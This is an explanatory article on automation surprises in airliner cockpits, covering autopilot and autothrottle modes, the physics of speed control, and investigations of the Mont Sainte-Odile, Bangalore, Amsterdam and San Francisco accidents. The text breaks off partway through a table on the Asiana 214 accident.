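# Automation surprise: when automated systems work as designed but miss what their operators want

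## What an automation surprise is and how automated flight works

An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The term comes from aviation. Researchers began to collect examples in the 1980s, when airlines were receiving the first "glass cockpit" aircraft. These had computer screens in place of many dials and a flight computer that could steer the aircraft along a whole programmed route.

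Pilots tend to describe an automation surprise as a question. The best known is "What is it doing now?", which researchers trace to Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added remarks from their own work with pilots, including "How did I get into this mode?", "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

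### Broken parts, false data and working automation

Sometimes the crew is surprised because a part has failed. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), an early NASA review, describes a flight on which the altitude preselect, a device that levels the aircraft at a chosen height, malfunctioned. The pilots did not notice, and the aircraft descended well below the altitude they wanted.

In other cases the logic is sound but the data reaching it are false. Wiener and Curry give the example of a twin-propeller Nord 262 with an autofeather system, which detects a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. Shortly after the aircraft took off from Los Angeles, the system feathered the right propeller because a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken, although the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left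 engine, the only one still providing thrust, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

In the cases that matter most here, every component works and the data are correct, but the automation works toward the target of its active mode while the crew wants something else. Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new equipment worked "as advertised" and was highly reliable, but also created opportunities for new and more serious human error. After incidents, designers often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true without explaining why a trained crew expected something different.

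Short incident reports do not always contain enough detail to sort incidents this way. Wiener and Curry relayed a report of an aircraft that levelled off with its throttles at idle and slowed almost to a stall before the crew added power. They could not tell whether the crew had been using the automatic throttle or had only assumed it was on.

### Flying by modes

In normal operations, an airliner's automation can control nearly everything the flight requires. *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (Sherry and Donnelly, 2019) describes the equipment as layers that manufacturers added over decades. At the bottom, computers stabilise the aircraft and regulate the engines from moment to moment. Above them are the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. At the top, the flight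 management computer holds the flight plan and calculates the altitudes and speeds for each leg. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight management computer together make up the autoflight system.

The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls to meet targets, which can come from two sources. One is a control panel in front of the pilots, where they dial in a speed, heading, altitude or rate of climb and press a button for the mode they want. (Boeing calls it the mode control panel and Airbus the flight control unit.) The other is the flight management computer, which holds a route the pilots have typed in. If they select vertical navigation, or VNAV, the computer sets the altitude and speed targets and the modes used to reach them. Lateral navigation, or LNAV, does the same for the route over the ground. Pilots can also fly by hand, or set the thrust by hand, and leave the rest to the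 automation. VNAV, LNAV, the autopilot and the autothrottle can each be on or off, which gives sixteen configurations. Sherry and Donnelly point out that no single display shows the crew which of the sixteen they have.

Hutchins, in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, defines a mode as a link between a performance target and a control axis, which can be pitch (nose up or down), roll or thrust. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, say that a pilot needs to know four things about any mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches the target or fails to. Vertical speed mode, for example, controls pitch, uses the measured rate of climb or descent, and has as its target the rate the pilot has set. If the aircraft can level itself off, the mode switches off at the selected altitude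 and another takes over.

That handover depends on the difference between an armed mode and an active one. An active mode is controlling the aircraft, while an armed mode takes control once some condition is met. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of smaller aircraft from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives an example that works in much the same way on an airliner. A pilot at about 5,000 feet selects 7,000 feet and a climb of 500 feet per minute. Vertical speed mode becomes active and altitude hold is armed. As the aircraft nears 7,000 feet, altitude hold becomes active without further action from the pilot.

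The mode annunciation, a line of short text on the main display, shows the crew which modes are active and which are armed, and many displays distinguish the two by colour. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for flight crews, tells pilots to check the annunciation after every action on the control panel, because pressing a button does not guarantee that the mode has engaged.

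Airliner automation grew more complex in stages. Hutchins begins with the Boeing 727, whose autopilot could hold an altitude that the pilot had already reached but could not level off at one by itself. The DC-10's autopilot could level off, and the aircraft also had an autothrottle with two modes, one for holding a given thrust and one for holding a given speed. The Boeing 757 and 767 introduced the full flight management computer. Each addition was useful, but the possible combinations of modes multiplied. One pilot boasted to Hutchins of six ways to climb or descend in a 737-300. The operations manual for another airliner, the MD-88, listed four ways to climb, and Hutchins found that these involved eleven different mode configurations.

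### Two ways to control speed

Several of the accidents in later sections turn on which control is looking after the airspeed. A pilot, human or automatic, can change speed with the engines or by raising and lowering the nose, and both also affect whether the aircraft climbs or descends. In still air, Newton's second law along the flight path gives, to a good approximation:

(T − D) / W = sin γ + (1/g) · dV/dt

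Here T is thrust, D is drag, W is weight, γ is the angle of climb (negative in a descent), V is airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The left side is the thrust that remains after overcoming drag, as a fraction of the aircraft's weight. This surplus goes into climbing, gaining speed, or both. The throttle mostly determines the size of the surplus, and pitch determines how much goes to each.

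There are two sensible ways to share out the work, and Airbus describes both, adding that a human pilot does the same.

| | Autopilot, using pitch | Autothrottle, using thrust | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed by pitch | Holds the speed | Holds a fixed thrust, often idle in a descent | Climb, descent |
| Speed by thrust | Holds a path, such as an altitude or a rate of descent | Holds the speed | Cruise, approach |

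When the autopilot controls speed with pitch during a descent, the engines stay at idle. The autopilot lowers the nose if the aircraft slows and raises it if the aircraft speeds up, so the rate of descent varies. On an approach to the runway, the crew needs the aircraft to follow a definite path, so the autopilot uses pitch to stay on it and the autothrottle adds thrust when the speed drops.

Either arrangement keeps the speed under control. A mixture in which pitch follows a path and thrust stays fixed is dangerous, because nothing controls the speed. Suppose the autopilot is holding altitude with the engines at idle, and drag exceeds thrust by 6% of the aircraft's weight, a plausible figure for a jet. With γ at zero, the equation gives dV/dt = −0.06g, so the aircraft loses a little over one knot every second. The autopilot has to keep raising the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slows.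 If nobody intervenes, the wing eventually stalls, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift.

The FAA chapter warns pilots of light aircraft, most of which have no autothrottle, about this. The autopilot can use pitch to control altitude or airspeed but not both, so a pilot who levels off from a descent without restoring power will end up in a stall. The same can happen to an airliner if its autothrottle is off or in a mode that does not regulate speed. Sherry and Donnelly list a series of accidents and incidents in which airliners in working order slowed dangerously in this way. One is the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, included the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control in the probable cause.

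Hutchins notes that vertical speed mode on the Boeing aircraft of the time did not protect against a stall in a climb. A climb rate that is safe at low altitude may require more thrust than the engines can produce in thinner air, and the aircraft then loses speed as the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold the selected rate.

The annunciations also don't always make clear which arrangement is in force. *Mode Behavior* gives the example of a descent mode labeled DES, in which pitch follows a computed path. Thrust should then control speed, but the thrust annunciation reads IDLE, and on most aircraft an idle descent means that pitch is controlling speed. A pilot who reasons from experience on other types will wrongly conclude that the same is true here, even though the label is accurate.

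### Targets and goals

A target is a value that a mode is set to reach or hold. A goal is what the crew wants from the flight, and the system may have no value that expresses it. According to the FAA chapter, an autopilot in heading mode ignores the programmed route and holds the selected heading "until fuel starvation". The pilot wants to fly that heading only until the next turn, but the mode contains the heading and not the point at which to stop following it.

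An ordinary descent shows how an automated system can work as designed but miss what its operators want. For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe in detail times when the flight management system had surprised them. One crew had planned to cruise at about 31,000 feet and had entered that altitude in the computer. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead, and they did so without changing the entry.

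Some time later, with VNAV, the autopilot and the autothrottle all on, the aircraft flew past the top-of-descent point on the crew's display without descending. By the time the pilots traced the problem to the old cruise altitude, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute, perhaps three times a normal rate, to get back to its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control, and the airspeed rose to the aircraft's maximum.

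The crew wanted to leave cruise in good time and arrive at a reasonable height and speed. The computer had an outdated cruise altitude and a path to follow. Once the aircraft was above that path, a very steep descent was an efficient way to get back to it, even if passengers or controllers might have preferred something else. The pilots had made a small mistake by leaving the old altitude in place, and it had no visible effect until the aircraft failed to descend.

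This has happened more than once. Sarter and Woods counted nine reports of VNAV failing to start a descent at the top-of-descent point among the 135 pilots who returned the questionnaire. These figures cannot give a rate per flight, because the pilots chose which events to describe and most of the 887 who received the questionnaire did not answer.

### Origins of the idea

Wiener and Curry had argued in 1980 that the question was now whether engineers should automate a function, not whether they could. They doubted that automation would eliminate human error, and the Nord 262 illustrates why. Its designers had fitted the autofeather system partly to stop crews shutting down the wrong engine, but its false activation led a crew to do just that. Three years later the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of automation". Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors*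 (2025) summarises it, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. Someone monitoring the automation still needs the skill to recognise that it has gone wrong and to take over.

Wiener's study of airline crews flying the Boeing 757 found that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about what automation did to workload and errors. About 55% of those with more than a year on the type agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the underlying problem was poor feedback rather than too much automation. From 1992 Sarter and Woods published pilots' own accounts, along with observations of crews in simulators. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a chapter in a standard handbook of human factors, is the reference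 that later work cites for the term.

### The conditions for a surprise

In Woods and Sarter's account, an automation surprise begins well before the crew notices anything wrong, when the automation is set up to do something other than what the crew believes. The cause may be a mode error, which is an action that would have been right in a different mode. It may also be an indirect mode change, which the crew did not directly command and which came from the system's logic, its sensors or an input made for another purpose. The crew usually discovers the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, when the plane flies past the top of descent or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover, though most such episodes end harmlessly.

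They conclude that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions converge:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding command from its operators.
2. The operators' mental models, their working understanding of how the automation behaves, have gaps.
3. Feedback about what the automation is doing, and what it will do next, is weak.

The late descent fits all of them. VNAV was supposed to start the descent by itself, so no pilot was pressing a button when the descent failed to begin. It did not occur to the crew that an old cruise altitude could stop the descent. The display kept showing a top-of-descent point where the aircraft was not going to start down.

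Woods and Sarter drew the list from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports rather than from an experiment that varied the conditions one at a time, so it does not show how much each condition contributes. Researchers still disagree about that. The following sections cover each condition, starting with how a crew enters a mode unintentionally.

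## How a crew ends up in a mode it did not intend

Crews get into unintended modes in two main ways. In one, a pilot uses a control that means different things in different modes and sets it for the wrong mode. In the other, the mode changes indirectly, without the crew commanding it. The best-known example of each is an early Airbus A320 accident. In both cases, the official investigators were less sure of the cause than later accounts suggest.

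### One knob for two modes

The A320 was the first aircraft with a flight path angle mode, in which the pilot selects an angle of descent in degrees and the autopilot holds it. It also had the usual vertical speed mode, set in feet per minute. Pilots set the target for both modes with the same knob, read it in the same window, and switched between modes with a separate button. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "33", leaving off the last two zeros.

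The two targets are far apart. On a steady slope:

vertical speed = groundspeed × tan(angle of descent)

At a groundspeed of 145 knots, or about 14,700 feet per minute, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute, because the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute at the same groundspeed gives a slope of nearly 13 degrees, about four times as steep.

Air Inter flight 148 was descending at 3,300 feet per minute when it hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had first planned to follow a radio beam towards one end of the runway, then circle and land from the other. The controller warned that departing traffic would delay this. The captain switched to the full approach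 procedure for the other end. That procedure used a beacon that gave bearing and distance but no glide path, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. The controller then shortened the procedure by using radar to guide the aircraft. In the briefing, the captain correctly converted the 5.5% slope on the chart to 3.3 degrees.

Air Inter's procedures required the crew to select flight path angle mode before turning towards the airport. The same button also changed the lateral mode from holding a heading to holding a track over the ground. The captain may have put off the change because the controller was giving the crew headings to fly. The turn then came out too tight, and both pilots concentrated on getting back to the approach line.

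The descent began at the correct distance, about 11 nautical miles from the beacon, and steadied at 3,300 feet per minute about 20 seconds later. The captain saw that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes, but neither pilot mentioned the rate of descent. The aircraft hit the mountain at about 2,600 feet, 58 seconds after the descent began, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

### How sure the investigators were

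The French commission could not identify what had happened "with any certainty". It made a tree of possible causes of the steep descent, splitting each branch in two until it could test or estimate what was left. It used the wreckage and recordings to rule out engine failure and structural damage, and almost ruled out a navigation fault. It thought a deliberate dive highly improbable because both pilots knew there was high ground below. It concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode throughout the descent.

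The commission was left with three explanations. In the first, the captain believed that flight path angle mode was active and dialled 3.3, having either forgotten to change mode or pressed the wrong button. (A button of identical shape, right beside the knob, switched the altitude reading to metres.) In the second, the captain knew that vertical speed mode was active but dialled 33 mechanically, because that was the number from the briefing. The commission rated both of these "quite probable". The third was an equipment fault, either a broken mode button or a value corrupted on its way to the autopilot, which the commission rated "not very probable".

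The commission's frequency estimates also favor a mode mix-up over a corrupted value. Going by incident reports, crews failed to notice a mix-up of this kind for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. The corruption fault had turned up in only one control panel in more than a million hours. Both figures are rough, and the commission warned that reporting systems always undercount. A corrupted value is also less likely because a random error would have had to produce the same two digits that the captain had briefed. This doesn't make a dead mode button less likely, since that would have produced the same result as forgetting to press the button.

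Dialling 33 would have been right in flight path angle mode, so both human explanations are mode errors. Only the first involves mode confusion, because in the second the captain knew the mode but had the wrong number in mind. A more prominent mode label might have helped in the first case but might have done little in the second. A window that showed "3300" in full could have helped in either.

Later accounts tend to leave out this uncertainty. The human factors consultant Victor Riley writes in Aviation Today that the crew selected a vertical speed by mistake. Flight International says only that the crew may have set the switch wrongly. It also reports that a French court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the aircraft's design, and that Airbus has since changed the autopilot interface.

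### What made the error easy

The commission was firmer about the controls than about the crew. In conclusions quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, it said the design of the vertical mode controls "could have contributed" to the accident. The mode button sat in the middle of the panel and the knob well to the right, so an interruption could easily separate two steps that belonged together. A pilot in a hurry could also start a descent just by turning the knob and pulling it out. The digits in the window were about three times the size of the letters that named the mode.

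Airbus taught pilots to check on the main display whatever they had selected on the panel. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism pointed out that pilots could not do this for a vertical speed or a flight path angle, because the main display did not show the selected value of either. Sarter and Woods had noticed the same problem by 1993. The two targets looked almost the same in the window, although "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken aloud.

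The commission also gave weight to the pilots' inexperience on the A320, which the captain had flown for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether other airline pilots would have done better. The pilots flew simulator approaches in flight path angle mode, with a head-up display as well as the usual instruments. During one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend rapidly below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had deviated significantly.

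Since the experimenter introduced the error, the result doesn't show how often pilots choose the wrong mode. The sample is also small. With 10 failures out of 12, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the unnoticed descent at Strasbourg to an unusually weak crew.

The same movement of the A320's thrust levers can also have different effects, depending on altitude. If a pilot abandons a landing above 100 feet and pushes the levers fully forward, the autothrottle stays engaged and the levers select its mode. Below 100 feet, the same movement disconnects the autothrottle and sets full thrust, as on an aircraft with ordinary throttles. Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which Sarter and Woods had 18 pilots abandon a landing this way from below 100 feet. Only one stayed within the speed limit for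 the flaps, by switching off all the automation. Five reached the aircraft's maximum operating speed close to the ground.

### Three ways into OPEN DESCENT

OPEN DESCENT is an A320 mode in which the engines go to idle and pitch controls the speed. In this mode the aircraft ignores any altitude limits that the crew has programmed for the descent. Sarter and Woods describe three ways to activate it:

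1. The pilot selects a lower altitude and pulls the altitude knob.
2. The pilot pulls the speed knob while expedite mode, which is for rapid climbs and descents, is active.
3. The pilot selects a lower altitude while the aircraft is capturing the previous one, meaning that it has begun to level off.

Pulling the altitude knob is a direct command to descend, but a pilot who pulls the speed knob is presumably thinking about speed. During a capture, just turning the altitude knob changes the mode.

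A few seconds earlier, the same turn of the knob would have had a much smaller effect. If the aircraft is descending in vertical speed mode and has not yet begun to level off (the altitude capture), selecting a lower altitude only changes where it will stop. The rate of descent stays the same and the autothrottle continues to hold the speed. The capture begins automatically, so a pilot who has not noticed it has no reason to expect the knob to do anything else.

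### Indian Airlines 605

This last route probably played a part in the crash of Indian Airlines flight 605, which came down short of the runway at Bangalore in clear weather on 14 February 1990. The crash killed 92 of the 146 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, the captain flying the aircraft was on the first of ten check flights required to qualify for command, with a check pilot in the right-hand seat.

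A High Court judge, K. Shivashankar Bhat, led the official inquiry. His *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (1990) sets out the flight recorder data second by second, along with the arguments about what they mean. The autopilot was off and the captain was flying by hand, with the autothrottle holding the speed. The flight director, which shows the pilot which way to move the nose to meet the active mode's targets, was on. The aircraft was descending at 1,000 feet per minute towards a selected altitude of about 3,300 feet, some 400 feet above the runway.

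It began to capture that altitude about 38 seconds before impact, and the capture lasted only two seconds. At about the time it ended, the captain asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute. The check pilot started to say something about the missed approach, the procedure for abandoning a landing. The autothrottle then left its speed-holding mode, and the engines stayed close to idle.

The recorder did not store the altitude in the selection window, so nobody could establish what the check pilot had done. Airbus argued that he had started turning the altitude knob up towards 6,000 feet, the altitude for a missed approach, and then flicked it back down when the system switched to a climb. Two of the inquiry's assessors, both pilots, rejected this account. On other recorded flights, the thrust command had jumped as soon as the pilots pushed the thrust levers forward. The two assessors inferred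 that it would also jump when a climb mode engaged, but on this flight it barely moved. Another assessor thought Airbus's version was close to the truth and that the thrust command would have risen gradually.

The Indian government preferred a simpler explanation, that the check pilot had most probably turned the wrong knob and selected an altitude of 700 feet instead of a descent of 700 feet per minute. The knobs for altitude and vertical speed were next to each other, and one pilot who gave evidence admitted having made the same mistake. Both theories involve selecting a lower altitude during the capture. The Court concluded that it was "not possible" to identify why the mode had engaged.

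### Where the early account differs

Sarter and Woods used Bangalore as their main example of an inadvertent mode change, citing a press article from 1990. They treated the selection of a lower altitude during capture as established, but the inquiry did not. Their account of what happened next also differs from the inquiry's.

In their version, the automation caused the crash by descending at an excessive rate to hold the selected speed without engine power. But Bhat shows that the autopilot was not flying. The captain raised the nose to try to stay on the approach path. With the engines at idle, nothing then controlled the speed, and it fell from the target of 132 knots to about 106. Lowering the nose as the flight director indicated would have kept the speed up but taken the aircraft below the approach path.

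The accounts also differ on timing. Sarter and Woods wrote that the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. According to the inquiry, the check pilot said "you are descending on idle open descent" about 25 seconds before impact. The Court estimated that full thrust would have saved the aircraft until about nine seconds before impact, which left the crew about 15 seconds to push the thrust levers forward.

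The pilots spent most of this time trying to correct the mode. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have made the autothrottle hold the speed again. The captain switched off one, but the other stayed on and the engines remained at idle. The Court thought one of the pilots had probably tried and failed to switch off the second. An automatic protection commanded full thrust about six seconds before impact, too late for the engines to respond.

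It is unclear whether both pilots missed the mode change at first. Airbus suggested that the check pilot had seen it and was waiting to find out whether the captain would, but two of the assessors thought the remark sounded surprised.

The difference in timing affects the lesson people draw from the accident. In Sarter and Woods's account, the crash was practically unavoidable by the time the crew understood the mode. In the inquiry's account, the unintended mode explains why the engines were at idle, but not why two experienced pilots who knew about it let the speed keep falling. The Court placed the probable cause in the period after the pilots knew about the mode, and blamed them for not moving the throttles.

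### Reversions

Some indirect mode changes need no input from the pilot at the time. In a reversion, the system switches from the selected mode to a fallback mode, often because the selected target would take the aircraft outside its speed limits.

A climb in vertical speed mode can cause an unintended mode change, because the aircraft slows if the selected rate is too high for the available thrust. Suppose that surplus thrust is 6% of the aircraft's weight and a pilot flying at 300 knots selects a climb of 3,000 feet per minute. The sine of the climb angle is then about 0.099, and the equation in the previous section gives dV/dt = −0.039g. The aircraft loses about three-quarters of a knot per second, or more than 20 knots in half a minute.

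On the A320, a reversion to OPEN CLIMB protects against this. The engines go to climb thrust and the autopilot lowers the nose to hold the speed. In the example, the aircraft could then climb at only about 1,800 feet per minute without slowing further.

The reversion protects the margin above the stall but gives up the selected rate of climb. If the crew chose 3,000 feet per minute to get above other traffic or to meet an altitude limit, the aircraft may not climb fast enough. The crew also has to notice that the aircraft is now in a mode nobody selected. These problems are still much better than a stall, which was the risk on the Boeing aircraft whose vertical speed mode had no such protection.

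The A320 has a similar protection for high speeds. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism notes that vertical speed mode would have reverted if flight 148 had reached 204 knots, 4 knots over the limit for its flap setting. The aircraft was at about 192 knots when the captain extended the airbrakes. The protection depended only on airspeed, so a steep descent towards a mountain did not trigger it by itself.

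When this reversion occurs, it leads to OPEN DESCENT or OPEN CLIMB, depending on the selected altitude. A crew on approach who have selected a higher altitude for a possible missed approach could therefore find the aircraft climbing when they want to land. At Bangalore, however, that higher setting would have helped because, as the Indian government pointed out, OPEN DESCENT cannot engage when the aircraft is below the selected altitude.

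Other reversions keep the aircraft on its current course when the autopilot loses a signal. According to Aviation Today, some aircraft switch to vertical speed mode if they lose the radio beam that guides them down to the runway, and they keep descending at the same rate. This keeps them close to the right path in case the signal comes back. If it doesn't, the aircraft continues down at that rate until somebody intervenes. Riley's example is a China Northern MD-82 that crashed short of the runway at Urumqi while descending at 800 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. The example doesn't fit exactly, though, because he also says the autopilot had disconnected and then reconnected in that mode.

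Pilots can't easily learn all these transitions. Riley cites a NASA study which found that 289 rules governed the changes between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and that the training material covered fewer than half of them. Some rules also conflict with what pilots want. On the MD-80, adjusting the vertical speed during a level-off could cancel the selected altitude, a problem that researchers later analysed formally.

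### When doing nothing is the error

Psychologists developed the idea of mode error for simpler machines, such as word processors. These machines respond only to the user's commands, so an error occurs only when the user does something. A typical error is typing a letter that the machine treats as a command. Donald Norman's summary was that designers cause more errors when they make the same action do different things in different modes.

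Sarter and Woods argued that this was too narrow for automation that acts by itself. An autoflight system can carry out a long series of steps after a single instruction, change mode along the way, and respond to input from the other pilot. A crew that has lost track of the mode can therefore get into trouble without touching anything. They called this failure to intervene an error of omission, rather than an error of commission such as dialling 33 in the wrong mode.

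The extension fits the original definition if doing nothing counts as an action. Leaving the throttles alone is right when the autothrottle is holding the speed but wrong when it has fixed the engines at idle. A pilot who mistakes the mode and so leaves them alone has made a mode error in much the same sense as one who turns the wrong knob.

Sarter and Woods saw this in a simulator when they had 20 airline pilots abandon a takeoff in a Boeing 737. Below 64 knots, according to Aviation Today, the 737's autothrottle keeps commanding takeoff thrust until the pilot disconnects it. Of the 20 pilots, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust and left it engaged. Some of them could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it at the time. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he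 was just following the standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing.

A more recent case involved no wrong input. Aerossurance's *B737 Speed Decay, Automation and Distraction* (2015) summarises an Australian investigation of a Boeing 737 that was climbing out of Adelaide in 2014. At about 25,000 feet the crew switched from VNAV to a simpler climb mode, probably because of turbulence, and meant to switch back. At 26,500 feet the autopilot changed its target, as designed, from an airspeed of 280 knots to Mach 0.69, a fixed fraction of the speed of sound. The two were equal at that height, but the airspeed that corresponds to a given Mach number falls as an aircraft climbs. The crew forgot to reselect VNAV. By the time the captain noticed, at 39,000 feet, the speed had fallen to 216 knots, the minimum for manoeuvring.

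A crew can also fail to notice that an expected mode change has not happened. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Its autopilot had been holding a heading since Alaska, when it should have been following a track across the Pacific. Riley suggests that the crew may never have selected the track-following mode, or may have selected it when the aircraft was more than 7.5 miles from the track, too far away for the mode to take over, and assumed that it had done so.

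The extended idea can explain why the Bangalore crew left the thrust levers alone for roughly the first ten seconds after the mode changed, provided that neither pilot had seen the change. Once the check pilot had named the mode aloud, the crew could no longer have believed that the autothrottle was holding the speed, so their failure to add thrust after that needs another explanation.

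## Modes that leave the engines at idle

Designers have good reasons to give an autothrottle modes and rules that keep the engines at idle. An airliner touches down with its throttles closed and often descends that way, and an accidental press of a switch on the runway should not increase thrust. In three accidents between 2009 and 2016, one of these modes or rules worked as designed when the crew needed thrust. As at Bangalore, pitch was following a path or a climb, so nothing controlled the speed.

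### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying, the captain was instructing him, and a third pilot was there to catch anything they missed.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) begins its account with a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. The 737 has two. The autothrottle takes its height from the left one and switches to the right one only if the left one's computer marks its data as unusable. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. This reading had to be false, since even an aircraft on the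 ground should show between −2 and −6 feet, but it was within the instrument's range. The computer labelled it as normal, no warning flag appeared, and the autothrottle kept using it. The Board never found out why the altimeter gave the false height.

The autothrottle uses radio height to decide when to close the throttles for landing. Just before touchdown the nose comes up to soften the landing, a movement called the flare, and a mode called "retard flare" brings the engines to idle. It engages when all of these conditions hold:

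- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flap setting is more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a speed-holding mode.
- The aircraft is not levelling off at a selected altitude or holding one.

The false height met the first condition, and the crew had already set the flaps to 15, but the mode could not engage while the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet. Air traffic control then lined the aircraft up with the runway only 5.5 nautical miles out, which left it about 170 feet above the glide path, the radio beam that marks the slope down to the runway. To get down to the beam, the crew selected vertical speed mode and a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. RETARD then appeared on both pilots' displays and the throttles closed, when the autothrottle should have kept holding the speed.

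| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway. The thrust annunciation is MCP SPD (holding the selected speed). |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew selects vertical speed. The annunciation changes to RETARD and the throttles close. |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The autopilot begins to follow the glide path. |
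| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew selects landing flaps, then a speed of 144 knots. |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed drops below the selected value. |
| 10:25:38 | | 126 | The frame around the airspeed turns amber and flashes. |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stick shaker vibrates the control columns to warn of a stall. |
| 10:25:56 | 350 | | The throttles reach full thrust, with the aircraft already stalled. |
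| 10:26:02 | 0 | | Impact. |

For most of this time, the crew wanted idle thrust because they had to lose height and speed together, and for about 75 seconds the aircraft did both. The sign of trouble after that was that the thrust did not come back up. The Board considered this kind of absence very hard to notice.

The equation in the opening section gives the thrust shortfall. Between 750 and 460 feet the aircraft lost 37 knots in 24 seconds, a deceleration of about 0.08g. On a 3-degree slope sin γ is −0.052, which gives (T − D)/W ≈ −0.13, so drag exceeded thrust by about 13% of the aircraft's weight. The descent offset about 5%, and the remaining 8% slowed the aircraft. Extra thrust equal to about 8% of the weight would have held 144 knots, and the autothrottle would normally have supplied it.

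The crew knew that a radio altimeter was faulty. The captain had remarked on it after a false landing gear warning, and the safety pilot mentioned it again about a minute before the stall warning. But they could not have known that the autothrottle depended on it. According to the Board, no 737 manual or training document for pilots explained that the autothrottle took its height from the left side, an arrangement left over from the original 737. The crew were flying with the right autopilot, which used the right altimeter and followed the glide path correctly. A crew could reasonably assume that a fault on the left would not affect an approach flown from the right. The Board called the result an automation surprise.

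The three pilots let the speed fall for another 24 seconds while all of them were busy with the landing checklist. The airline's rules had required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, because the checklist was unfinished and the engines were at idle, but they continued. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust at the stall warning would still have saved the aircraft. The first officer pushed the throttles about halfway forward, but the captain then took control, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but the throttles stayed at idle for several more seconds.

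Boeing's safety board had discussed this combination in 2004, after negative radio heights triggered the landing mode on two flights, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that there was no safety problem, because the fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Boeing's yearly figures show seven reported early activations in about 44 million flight hours from 1999 to 2008, but crews did not report most of the faults. Data from the accident aircraft contained 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, and its flight recorder showed that the landing mode had engaged early on two recent flights. Neither crew had reported this, because the fault did not recur.

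The Board argued that Boeing should have warned airlines in 2004 because of the "unsafe autothrottle design". Some critics think the Board was still too lenient on Boeing. A 2020 New York Times investigation, summarised in Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, claimed that the Dutch report left out or played down criticism of Boeing after pressure from the company and US safety officials.

### Asiana 214

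A false reading set off the Turkish accident, but two actions by the pilot put Asiana flight 214 into a similar state. The Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco airport on 6 July 2013, and three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The pilot flying had logged more than 9,000 hours, but UPI's news report on the investigation, *NTSB* (2013), gives only 43 of them on the 777.

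Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway. The aircraft descended too slowly and was well above the 3-degree path at that point. To descend faster, the pilot selected flight level change, a mode for moving from one altitude to another. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* describes what the autothrottle did next.

| Pilot's action | Autothrottle mode | Result |
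|---|---|---|
| Descends on autopilot, too high | SPD | The autothrottle holds the speed. |
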